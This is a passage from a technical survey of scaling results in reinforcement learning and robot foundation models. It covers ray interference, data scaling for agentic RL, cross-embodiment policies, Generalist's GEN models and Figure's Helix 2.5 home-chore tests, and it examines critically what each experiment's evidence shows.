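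The researchers conjecture that an agent needs more capacity if it keeps adding skills, but can reuse the capacity it has if it replaces fighting with pathfinding. A smaller network would then have the advantage, because it can train on more frames with the same compute. The agents defeated fewer enemies as they got better at entering the dungeon, which fits this explanation. A version of the game that required fighting on the first floor would test it directly.

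They connect the reversal to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues named in *Ray Interference* (2019). It arises only if improving one skill interferes with another, which is common when skills share a network, and if the agent's current ability determines what it gets to learn from.

Schaul and colleagues worked out the effect in a very simple task, where the agent sees one of two signals and has to choose the matching action. If p is the agent's chance of success at one of the signals, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

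- p(1 − p) in reinforcement learning
- 1 − p in supervised learning, where a teacher gives the right answer.

At a success rate of 1%, these are about 0.01 and 0.99. The RL agent learns a hundred times more slowly because it rarely does the right thing and so rarely earns a reward. A small early lead in one skill can then determine which skill the agent learns first. The agent improves at the skill it already does better, and interference makes it worse at the other. Once it has mastered the first, it has to learn the second from a very low success rate, and its total score hardly moves for a long time. In larger versions of the task with eight signals, each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

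Because the reversal broke the usual pattern at the 10¹⁴ budget, the researchers left that budget out of the Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate. That is reasonable, but a developer with only small runs could have drawn the wrong conclusion about network size. Similar reversals might occur at larger budgets, when the agent meets new floors and enemies.

This is why Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law fits every environment. They think an agent's scaling depends on how each game's rules and rewards interact. They tested only A2C, so scaling may also depend on the algorithm.

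Each agent in this study was tested on new levels but learned only one game, so the results don't show whether training a shared network on more tasks helps or hurts it. Generalists could be harder to predict. Schaul and colleagues list learning several tasks at once among the situations where ray interference can arise, and a network that learns hundreds of tasks has many more ways for improvement on one to worsen performance on another.

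### Environments, tasks and trajectories

The other study asks which kind of training data helps most. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues trained language models by RL to solve mathematics problems with code, repair software, use websites and operate apps. They count three quantities separately:

- **Environments:** the number of different settings the agent works in. A setting consists of its tools, the kinds of information it stores, its rules for responding to actions and its method of checking the result. A change to any of these makes a new environment.
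- **Tasks:** the number of different assignments.
- **Trajectories:** the average number of attempts at each task in each environment where the agent practices it.

In software repair, for example, an environment is a code repository with its editing tools and test system, a task is a particular bug to fix, and a trajectory is one attempt to fix it.

The researchers convert the success rate p on new tasks into an error, L = −log(p). A success rate of 30% gives an error of about 1.2, and 50% gives about 0.7. Leaving out a small correction for the way environments and tasks interact, the fitted law is

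L = L_∞ + A·T^(−a) + B·E^(−b) + C·R^(−c),

where E, T and R are the numbers of environments, tasks and trajectories, and L_∞ is the error that more data can't remove. Each of the other terms is the part of the error that more of one quantity would reduce.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the exponents are 0.36 for environments, 0.23 for tasks and 0.09 for trajectories. Doubling a quantity multiplies its term by 2 raised to the negative of its exponent, which for environments is 2^(−0.36), or about 0.78.

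| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in its term from doubling | Increase needed to halve its term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.36 | 22% | about 7 times |
| Tasks | 0.23 | 15% | about 20 times |
| Trajectories | 0.09 | 6% | about 2,200 times |

The last figure is only an illustration, since no experiment went nearly that far, but it shows how little gain the fitted law predicts from repeating the same tasks.

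The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of work tested. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the exponents on mathematics and coding were 0.41, 0.26 and 0.11. Model size had an exponent of 0.30 across models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, so doubling the size cuts the model-size term by about 19%.

He and colleagues gave every agent in these tests the same number of attempts and updates, so agents with more environments did not get more practice overall. An agent with 32 times as many environments had only a thirty-second of the practice in each, but it still did better. More trajectories did mean more practice, and correcting for this shrank the benefit of trajectories further.

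### What doubling buys in practice

Cutting one term by 22% improves the agent by much less than 22%. Before the main experiments, He and colleagues ran calibration tests on Qwen3-8B to choose standard amounts of data: 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and eight trajectories. Doubling each of these in turn raised the success rate by only 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points.

The starting point can also matter more than the exponent. Going from two trajectories per task to four raised success from 25.4% to 28.6%, the largest gain in the calibration tests, including those that doubled the number of environments. A developer with very few trajectories per task may therefore benefit from adding more of them first, even though they have the smallest exponent.

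The fitted constants don't match these tests well either. According to the law for Qwen3-8B, going from 128 to 256 environments should have raised success from 30.4% to about 34%, but it reached only 31.2%. He and colleagues draw the safer conclusion, claiming only that the order of the exponents is general, not their values.

The researchers used results from models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to choose the data for a 14-billion-parameter model, which they trained with four times the largest budget used for the smaller models. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% and measured 51.3%. A run that used almost all of the same budget on repeated attempts reached 42.9%. This is useful evidence for planning, though it tests one allocation at one larger scale. The plan also required 500 environments, but the software could generate only 384 distinct kinds, so the researchers made up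 the rest by placing existing kinds in different worlds.

An environment cost about $4.10 to generate and a task about $0.18, so adding tasks can be a better use of money even when environments have the larger exponent. But new tasks helped little when the agent had only a few environments to practice in. AdA also generalized better with a larger pool of tasks, but each of its tasks could have new rules and a new landscape, which He and colleagues would count partly as new environments.

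Much of the benefit of new environments came from using different worlds, the researchers' term for settings such as code repositories, apps or websites. With the total held at 64 environments, switching from 64 versions of one repository to eight versions each of eight repositories raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. The same change with apps raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%. Changing only an environment's starting content, and not its tools or rules, helped even less than repeated attempts.

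This is better evidence about generalization than the Starpilot and Craftax results, because the agents had to work in repositories and apps they had never seen. But the tasks were still new examples of a familiar kind of work, and the comparison included at most eight worlds. Greater variety may also influence what agents learn to aim for, including reward itself, and success rates don't measure that. He and colleagues point out that two agents with the same success rate can also differ in how much damage they do when they fail.

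## One policy for many robot bodies

Robot developers rely heavily on demonstrations, and few laboratories can record enough on their own. Pooling recordings from many laboratories gives a policy far more training data, but the recordings come from robots with different bodies. It isn't obvious that data from one body helps a policy control another, or that a small model can use it. Most experiments on these questions use imitation learning.

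### Why robots can't simply swap recordings

Suppose two laboratories each record an arm picking up a cup. One arm has six joints and the other has seven, so each step contains six joint angles in one recording and seven in the other. Even if the policy ignored the extra joint, the same angles would put the two hands in different places, because the arms have different proportions. One laboratory mounts its camera above the table and the other on the wrist, so the same cup looks different and moves differently in the image. The first arm takes five commands a second and the second takes 20. If each command moves the hand forward by one centimeter, the first hand travels at 5 centimeters a second and the second at 20.

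*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) points out that robots that look alike can differ in how they move and how their controllers respond, so camera images don't always show which body a policy is controlling.

### Ways to share actions

The simplest remedy is to pad shorter actions with zeros, as TD-MPC2 did. This lets one network produce every robot's actions, but the numbers still mean different things on different robots. The third number might bend an elbow on one robot and turn a wrist on another, so the network has to learn the difference.

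Another approach, described in *Latent Policy Steering* (2026), gives each type of action its own output layer, or head, on top of a shared network, or trunk. The trunk learns from all the robots, but each head learns only from robots that use its type of action, and a robot with a new type of action needs a new head.

Developers can also describe actions as movements of the hand and leave each robot's own software to work out the joint angles. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) defines an arm action as

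action = T_now^(−1) · T_target,

where T_now is the current position and orientation of the hand relative to the robot's base, and T_target is where the hand should go. The formula expresses the target from the hand's point of view. If one robot's hand moves from 30 to 32 centimeters in front of its base and another's moves from 50 to 52, both actions are "2 centimeters forward".

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that describing actions as hand movements became more useful, and sometimes better than using joint angles, when a policy learned from two kinds of robot. But a shared description of movement doesn't remove the differences between controllers. In *SPACE* (2026), a policy that sent its predicted hand movements straight to the robot failed every time because the arm stopped short of its targets. The policy needed an adapter to turn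 each desired movement into the right command.

Using hand movements also lets people collect data without a robot. A person does ordinary tasks with a handheld, camera-equipped gripper that records its own path. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). The recordings contain no motor commands, but people can make them in any home or workplace they can enter.

### Open X-Embodiment and RT-X

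*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of pooling data from different robots. It combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The experiments used data from nine kinds of robot arm.

The data from different robots were aligned only roughly. Every action was converted to seven numbers for the hand and gripper, but those numbers could represent positions or speeds, and each dataset kept its own coordinate system. The same seven numbers could therefore produce very different motions on two robots.

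The researchers trained two existing designs on the pool. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters. RT-2-X has 55 billion and started as a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. Vision-language models extended to robot actions are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

On five small datasets, RT-1-X had a mean success rate 50% higher, in relative terms, than the models the laboratories had built for their own robots. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own model on four of the five. The same network trained on each dataset alone did no better on average than the laboratories' models, so the gain came from the pooled data.

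Where a robot already had a lot of data, pooling made the small network worse:

| Test | RT-1, one dataset (35 million) | RT-1-X, pooled data (35 million) | RT-2-X, pooled data (55 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues concluded that pooled data can help a robot that already has plenty of its own data, but only if the model is large enough. The table gives stronger evidence that small models don't benefit than that large ones do. RT-2-X clearly beat the single-dataset network only at Stanford, and it had also been trained on web data, so its size was not its only advantage.

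A second experiment gives better evidence that the large model gained from other robots' data. It tested Google's robot on skills and objects that appeared in the WidowX arm's recordings but not in its own. A 55-billion-parameter model trained only on the Google robot's data succeeded at 27.3% of these tasks. Training on the pooled data raised this to 75.8%, but leaving out the WidowX recordings lowered it to 42.8%. In a separate test with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, pooling made almost no difference (62% without, 61% with). Other robots' data therefore taught the Google robot particular skills but didn't make it better at handling unfamiliar scenes.

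Model size also mattered. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2-X with the same pooled data and inputs scored only 14.5% on the borrowed skills, although showing it a short history of images raised this to 44.4%. But the researchers didn't report a 5-billion-parameter model trained only on the Google robot's data, so the smaller model may have benefited less from the pooled data, or it may have been worse at everything.

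### StarVLA-α: one model against the specialists

*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model can match separate models across very different robot bodies. The researchers took Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, added a small output network, and trained it on demonstrations from four simulated benchmarks. They first trained a specialist for each benchmark and then one generalist on all four, with every action padded to 32 numbers.

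| Simulated test | Specialists | One generalist |
|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Google's robot, matched visuals | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Google's robot, varied visuals | 70.2% | 69.8% |
| Two-armed robot, clean scenes | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| Two-armed robot, randomized scenes | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| Humanoid in a kitchen | 53.8% | 57.3% |

On the fourth benchmark, LIBERO, the generalist and the specialist scored within 0.3 points of each other on every part. Sharing one network therefore lowered scores by at most 1.7 points, and it raised the humanoid's score by 3.5. The comparison slightly favors the generalist, because its training run was larger than a specialist's.

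Padding also did at least as well as more complex ways of sharing actions. The humanoid's success rate was 57.3% with padding, 53.5% with separate heads, and 52.3% with a unified action space designed for many robots. A strong vision-language model can apparently recognize the robot from the images and instructions and produce the right kind of action. That should be easy when there are only a few bodies and each appears in its own simulated scenes, but it may get harder with many similar robots.

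Ye and colleagues trained the generalist at three sizes. Increasing it from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters added 18.1 points on the WidowX arm and 6.6 on the humanoid, but increasing it from 4 billion to 8 billion added less than one point. The model therefore had to be fairly large, but far smaller than 55 billion parameters. These results don't show whether sharing one policy across robots hurts small models more, since that would require comparing the generalist with specialists at each size.

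### More hours from nine robots

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, used real robots to test the effect of the amount of training data. Their model, LingBot-VLA, learned from about 20,000 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling nine kinds of two-armed robot. Each arm had six or seven joints, and the camera arrangements varied.

To test scaling, the researchers increased the pre-training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and then fine-tuned each model on demonstrations of 25 tasks. Average success rose throughout, with no sign of leveling off. The trends were broadly similar on three types of robot, which makes it less likely that the gain came from a peculiarity of one machine.

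Most attempts still failed, however. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks, with four types of robot and 130 demonstrations per task, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 13.0% for π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. Both models often completed part of a task, and LingBot-VLA completed about 35% of the steps on average.

All four of the robots tested were also in the pre-training data. Adding hours of data therefore added recordings of the robot under test as well as of the others, so the experiment doesn't show how much the other bodies contributed. Results from another model in the comparison, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, suggest that a robot's own data matters a great deal. It succeeded in 14.3% of attempts on the one robot that Wu and colleagues say featured heavily in its pre-training, and in 3% to 6% on the other three.

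### Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and handheld grippers

Xiaomi (2026) trained its model mostly on recordings made by people using handheld grippers. It collected more than 100,000 hours of these recordings in, by its own count, over 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces. This was too much video to label by hand, so a vision-language model spent about two weeks describing how the objects and grippers moved in each short clip. A second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from Xiaomi's own robots, to connect these skills to robot bodies and ordinary instructions.

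To save computing power, the researchers used only about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours in the scaling experiments. They trained a 5.1-billion-parameter model on different shares of this data, and separately trained models of three sizes on all of it. After the second stage, they tested each model on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places and with objects the robots had not seen.

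| Gripper data | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| About 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| About 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% |

This is strong evidence that data from another "body" can help a robot, since the gripper recordings contain no robot. The model trained without them never managed the shoe task, even though it still had the second stage of robot training. With all 20,000 hours, it succeeded 75% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how the recordings compare with an equal amount of extra robot data, which would have been far more expensive to collect.

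*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes the amount of data as the main bottleneck, because model size had less effect on errors in predicting held-out movements. On real robots, the effects of data and model size were closer. Eight times as much data cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%, a relative reduction of about 19% per doubling. Four times as many parameters cut it from 39% to 21%, or about 26% per doubling, although most of that reduction came from the first increase in size. Model sizes were compared only on the full 20,000 hours of data, so the results don't show whether a larger model gains more from extra data.

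Xiaomi says that success rises "steadily and predictably". The rise is steady, but Xiaomi did not publish a forecast for a larger run and then check it, which Zheng and colleagues did for Craftax. Xiaomi also did not test how much the remaining 80,000 hours added.

### What 327 papers show

These results fit a pattern that was already visible in 2024. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers on robot models and on language models used in robotics. Only 13% included any test of scale. For each test with at least three points, they fitted the usual power law with a constant,

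error = a·X^(−b) + E,

where X is the amount of data, the number of parameters or the training compute, and E is the error that scaling can't remove.

The exponent b averaged 0.28 for data and 0.25 for model size. With an exponent of 0.28, ten times as much data removes about 47% of the error above E. The failure rates in Xiaomi's data experiment correspond to an exponent of about 0.3 if E is zero, close to this average. At the median exponents, which were lower, halving the error above E takes about 24 times as much data or 56 times as many parameters.

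More data helped much less on new tasks than on tasks like those in training. The average exponent was 0.16 for new tasks and 0.39 for familiar ones, so ten times the data would remove about 30% of the reducible error on new tasks and 59% on familiar ones. Only two tests of model size on new tasks were usable, far too few to estimate an exponent.

The true averages are probably lower, because a meta-analysis includes only experiments that researchers chose to report. Sartor and Thompson suspect that papers tend to leave out tasks on which the robot always failed. A laboratory that pooled its data and saw no gain may not have published. The analysis also kept only exponents that showed improvement with diminishing returns, which left 34 of 43 tests of model size and would have excluded any test in which larger models did worse.

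The power-law fits are also weaker evidence than they look. As with Gato, many tests had only three data points, too few to support a power law. All the evidence on compute came from a single paper, and some studies tested robots in situations that overlapped with their training. The exponents measure the effect of adding data or parameters, not more kinds of robot body, so they can't show whether training on a mix of robots helped.

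### When other bodies bring no gain

Several later studies suggest that training on many robots often has no clear advantage over training on one. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) reports that policies trained on many robots often do not significantly outperform those trained only on the target robot's data. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that pre-training on good, consistent data from one robot could match or beat pre-training on the Open X-Embodiment collection, even when the model then had to adapt to a different robot. Gato's earlier simulated stacking tests also suggested this.

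Pre-training on badly matched robot data can reduce performance. In one of the StarVLA-α experiments, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on the Open X-Embodiment collection before fine-tuning, and success on the humanoid's kitchen tasks fell from 53.8% to 27.8%. Pre-training on a dataset that included the two-armed benchmark's robots helped on that benchmark when demonstrations were scarce, but it also hurt the humanoid. Yet training on all four benchmarks together had helped the humanoid. One possible reason is that joint training includes the target robot's data throughout, while pre-training on other robots first can make the model lose some of what it learned from the web.

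Replacing a robot's own data also has a different effect from adding to it. In *EWAM* (2026), a policy trained on 90 robot recordings succeeded 70% of the time. With 60 robot recordings and 30 of people, success fell to 40%, and training on human data beforehand raised it only to 60%. By contrast, *EgoX* (2026) reports that adding other robots' demonstrations to human ones during pre-training improved performance under familiar conditions in five of six combinations of task and robot.

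In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether recordings from a humanoid robot's old hardware were still useful after the robot received new cameras and a new gripper. They ran 60 trials of each policy.

| Task on the new hardware | New data only | With old data added |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower, 4.3 hours of new data | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Inserting a flower, 15.6 hours of better new data | 23.3% | 86.7% |
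| Inserting a pen, already learned well | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Wang and colleagues think a policy must learn to recognize the stages of a task, such as approaching, grasping and inserting, before it can match old recordings to the right stage. A policy that already performs near the maximum has little left to improve. This would explain why pooled data sometimes seems useless, but the evidence for a threshold is weak. Only one task was below it, and the second batch of flower data was better as well as larger.

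**Conflicting updates.** Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, used offline RL to teach 16 simulated robots (nine with four legs, six with two and one with six) to walk. When the recorded data showed expert walking, a shared policy did as well as separate ones, with average rewards of 63.4 and 63.3. When 70% of the data came from early, clumsy practice, sharing a policy lowered the average only slightly, from 39.4 to 37.6, but some robots' rewards changed far more. The four-legged Unitree Go2 rose from 13.8 to 52.4, while the humanoid Unitree G1 fell from 78.9 to 0.9.

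The researchers trace this to the gradients, the directions in which each robot's data would push the network's weights. They compared pairs of robots using

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|),

which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Negative values became more common as the data got worse and the bodies more varied. Robots with similar bodies tended to agree, so the many four-legged robots reinforced each other, while the few humanoids were outnumbered. Among the six robots whose rewards changed most, those with better-aligned gradients gained more. Six robots can't establish the cause, but the remedy gives some support to this explanation.

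Abe and colleagues grouped the robots by their joints, proportions and motors, then updated the policy for one group at a time. On the clumsy forward-walking data, this raised the average reward from 36.6 to 51.2. Part of the gain came from making more updates, but the grouped policy still scored about 8 points higher than an ordinary policy given the same number of updates. Grouping the robots mainly by their number of legs worked slightly worse than not grouping them, so visible differences in shape are a poor guide to which robots should learn together.

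## Generalist and Figure: more human data for robot models

Recording people is much cheaper than recording robots, which is why Xiaomi used handheld grippers. Two other companies, Generalist and Figure, have built their strategy on recordings of people doing ordinary work. Each uses imitation learning to pretrain a large network to predict the recorded movements, then adapts it to a robot with much less data for each task. Generalist has also used RL to improve performance on particular tasks, and Figure has used it to teach a robot to move its whole body stably.

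### GEN-0: when a small model stops improving

Many robot models start from a vision-language model, but Generalist trained GEN-0, which it presented in November 2025, directly on recordings of physical work. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours being added each week. LingBot-VLA, by comparison, was trained on about 20,000 hours. Generalist later said that the recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices, and that the base model was trained on no robot data.

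Generalist compared models of different sizes by how well they predicted the next movement in a long task that it had kept out of training. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, even with more training. The company calls this ossification, a term from research on language models. Models with 6 billion and 7 billion parameters kept improving, and the larger one did slightly better.

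These results put the threshold somewhere between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters for this design and dataset. That fits the results for StarVLA-α and Xiaomi's models, which gained much more from growing to 4 or 5 billion parameters than from growing further.

To measure the effect of data, Generalist pretrained models on different shares of its recordings and then fine-tuned each of them on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining lowered the prediction error on all 16. The company describes the trend with a power law,

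L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the error after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. Generalist uses the formula to estimate, for example, how well a model would predict the movements of someone sorting and hanging clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences.

Some error will remain however much data is added, because two people will hang up the same shirt in different ways and no model can predict which way the next person will choose. The formula has no constant for this error, so it wrongly predicts that total error will eventually fall to almost nothing. The curve must flatten at some point, though it may do so far beyond today's amounts of data.

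Generalist also tested the models on real robots in blind comparisons. When the models had only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks themselves, more pretraining raised their success rate. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, still required more than 550 hours of task data as well as all of the pretraining data.

### Why prediction error can mislead

A robot can predict people's movements better and still do a job worse. Generalist measures the squared distance between the recorded action a* and the predicted action â:

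error = |a* − â|².

Suppose a glass stands between a robot's hand and a plate. In the recordings, half the people reach around it to the left (−1) and half to the right (+1). A policy that always goes left has a squared error of 0 on half the recordings and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. A policy that goes straight ahead (0) has a squared error of 1 every time, which is half that average, but it knocks over the glass on every attempt.

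Generalist therefore uses a second measure, the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. Roughly, this is low when the model's movements are ones that people make, so the policy that goes left scores better. The company used both measures to compare eight pretraining datasets. Models that scored well on both tended to do best after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Models with a high prediction error but a low divergence tended to keep several ways of doing a task, which can help if RL comes next, since RL needs varied attempts. So the model with the lowest prediction error is not necessarily the best starting point. Generalist also concluded that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the volume.

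Prediction error also doesn't measure how well a robot recovers from its own mistakes, such as standing over a basket with nothing in its hand. It is still useful, because in the experiments on GEN-0, more pretraining both lowered the error and raised success on real robots, and Xiaomi found the same. But nobody has published a reliable way to convert prediction error into a success rate, so we can't yet use forecasts of the error to predict how often a robot will finish the job.

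### GEN-1 and 99% success

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with about 500,000 hours of pretraining data. For each new task, Generalist gave it about one hour of robot data, from which it had to learn both the task and the robot's body. The company compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
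| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. In other demonstrations it folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed more than 1,800 blocks without help.

The first two columns show the effect of pretraining, because the task and the design stayed the same. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to attribute to pretraining data alone. The data less than doubled, while the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. If failures fell with data at the average rate in Sartor and Thompson's survey (an exponent of 0.28), the additional hours of data would have reduced the failure rate only to about 30%.

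Most of the improvement must therefore have come from elsewhere. Generalist lists more computing power, better pretraining methods, RL on the robot's own experience, human guidance and changes to how the model runs. It describes GEN-1 as a system rather than just a set of weights. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed, but Generalist credits learning from experience with part of the speed, since the robot became faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks.

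Generalist acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%, and that some jobs need higher reliability or speed than GEN-1 offers. The results come from versions of the model adapted to each task. In this report's terms, these versions are closer to a set of specialists built on a shared base than to one generalist agent.

### GEN-1.5: a demonstration as a prompt

GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can attempt a new task without any change to its weights. As Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes it, the procedure is:

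1. A person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which record the sensor data and movements. This takes 3 to 12 seconds. A recording from the robot itself also works.
2. An operator drags the recording into the model's memory, which holds 30 seconds.
3. The rest of the memory holds what the robot is currently sensing, and updates as it moves.
4. The model works out what to do from the example and controls the robot, at 100 steps a second, from whatever position the objects are now in.

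Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts. Generalist then trained GEN-1.5 for just ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and the success rate rose to 83%. A gradient step is a single update of the network's weights, and adapting a robot model to a new task can take tens of thousands of them. On one task, GEN-1.5 reached 66.5% after a single step on one minute of data.

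The trained models had about 50 demonstrations and the prompted model had one, so the 24-point gain doesn't show that training works better than prompting.

The 59% looks more impressive when compared with earlier agents' results. Gato had gained little from prompts like this, and AdA could adapt without weight changes only because it was trained to. GEN-1.5 was not trained to do this. Its pretraining data consisted of continuous stretches of recorded activity, with no sudden jumps from a demonstration to a different scene.

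Generalist isn't sure why the ability appeared, but it may be because physical work is repetitive. Someone packing boxes does almost the same thing every few seconds, so a network can predict the next movement better by using the movements from the last box. It may process a demonstration in its memory as if it were the previous repetition of the task.

It is also unclear how new the tasks were. Generalist did not deliberately add them to the pretraining data, but people often open jars in homes and warehouses, so the data probably includes similar actions. The company describes this kind of adaptation as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows." A closed jar in front of a robot is also a strong hint about what to do, so testing the robot with no demonstration, or with a demonstration of a different task, would show how much the demonstration contributes.

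Some of the demonstrations do suggest that the prompt matters. Generalist prompted the robot to unzip a pencil pouch and then to take money out of it, two different actions on the same object. When the operator put both recordings into the memory together, the robot did one task and then the other, with movements in between that neither recording contained. It could also follow some demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although its pretraining contained no simulated data. In some cases it copied a person's bare hands after watching them through its cameras.

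The lightly trained models also improvised. After five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot used a banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it used the pan to pick up the block and tip it into the bowl. Generalist searched almost 1.9 million recorded scenes for similar activities and found nothing close. Improvisation is useful when something goes wrong, but it can also lead a robot to do things that nobody requested. For example, models trained only to put one block in a bowl sometimes started sorting several blocks by color.

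Generalist trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months and changed both its design and its training methods during that time. The results are therefore good evidence that extensive pretraining can make new tasks much easier to teach, but they don't isolate the effect of data. The tasks were also short, and the company says that prompted skills are more brittle than trained ones.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

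Figure, a California company, makes humanoid robots and a series of models called Helix to control them. Its training data come from Index, a collection of human activity recorded through a phone app. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company first tried to buy such data, but suppliers couldn't provide enough high-quality data to meet its needs. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people now contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. At that rate, Index grows by about 50,000 hours a day and would match all of GEN-0's pretraining data in less than six days.

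Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* had shown that a humanoid could learn from human video, without any robot data, how to walk to places in response to spoken or written requests. Helix 2.5, which Figure announced on September 17, 2026, was a much harder test because the robot also had to handle objects.

Figure started with random weights and pretrained the model on Index alone. It then fine-tuned three versions, one per chore, on data collected in other places. Finally, it took its robots to 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, wrote that the robots were working there "without any new training."

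Figure calls this zero-shot, which in this test means doing a familiar chore in an unfamiliar home with unfamiliar objects. The robot had trained on all three chores, but Figure collected no data in the homes and, for each chore, used the same weights in all 30. Figure used an AI model and then human reviewers to check that the toys, towels and bedding in the homes were absent from the task data.

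A robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Time limits also applied, such as one minute per toy. The results below come from Figure's own chart, reproduced in Park's (2026) *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of the company's write-up.

| Chore | Requirement for success | Without Index | With Index |
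|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows in place and the duvet spread | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

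The model without Index had the same design, task data and tests. The tests were blind, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese news report. The comparison is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a humanoid work in new homes. Attempts in the same home may succeed or fail together, so 420 attempts are less informative than they seem, but the difference between the models is far too large to be luck.

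The comparison is less informative about whether Index is the best starting point. The other model began with random weights, so it had to learn both vision and movement from the task data alone. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, began as a vision-language model. A version of Helix 2.5 that started the same way would have been a stronger baseline.

Index probably also contains many recordings of people doing these same chores. 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, reports that none of the three made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But the collection is so large that 1% of a single day's recordings at the current rate would be about 500 hours.

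Reinforcement learning (RL) had a limited role in Helix 02. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a separate network, System 0, kept the robot's movements stable and natural. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion and from RL in simulation, and it replaced over 100,000 lines of hand-written code. The two models in the 30-home test differed only in their pretraining, so the rise from 8% to 56% came from imitation.

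### How small failures add up

A chore consists of many steps, and its success rate can be much lower than the robot's success rate at each step. If a robot succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, and failures are independent, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ.

Take a room with 14 toys:

| Success rate per toy | Chance of collecting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 81% | 5% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 93.7% | 40% |
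| 97% | 65% |
| 99% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

On this simple model, Helix 2.5's 40% success rate at tidying implies about 93.7% success per toy, and the 5% rate of the version without Index implies about 81%. Pretraining multiplied the number of tidy rooms by eight but cut failures per toy by only about two thirds. The drop in failures per toy is probably a better measure of how much the robot's skill changed.

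Real failures are not independent. A robot may do well in a bright, open room and badly in a cramped one, and it can often try again after dropping something. If the failures were concentrated in a few difficult homes, the average success rate per toy would be lower than 93.7%. The calculation still shows why long chores are demanding, since a robot that fails with one toy in a hundred leaves about one room in eight unfinished.

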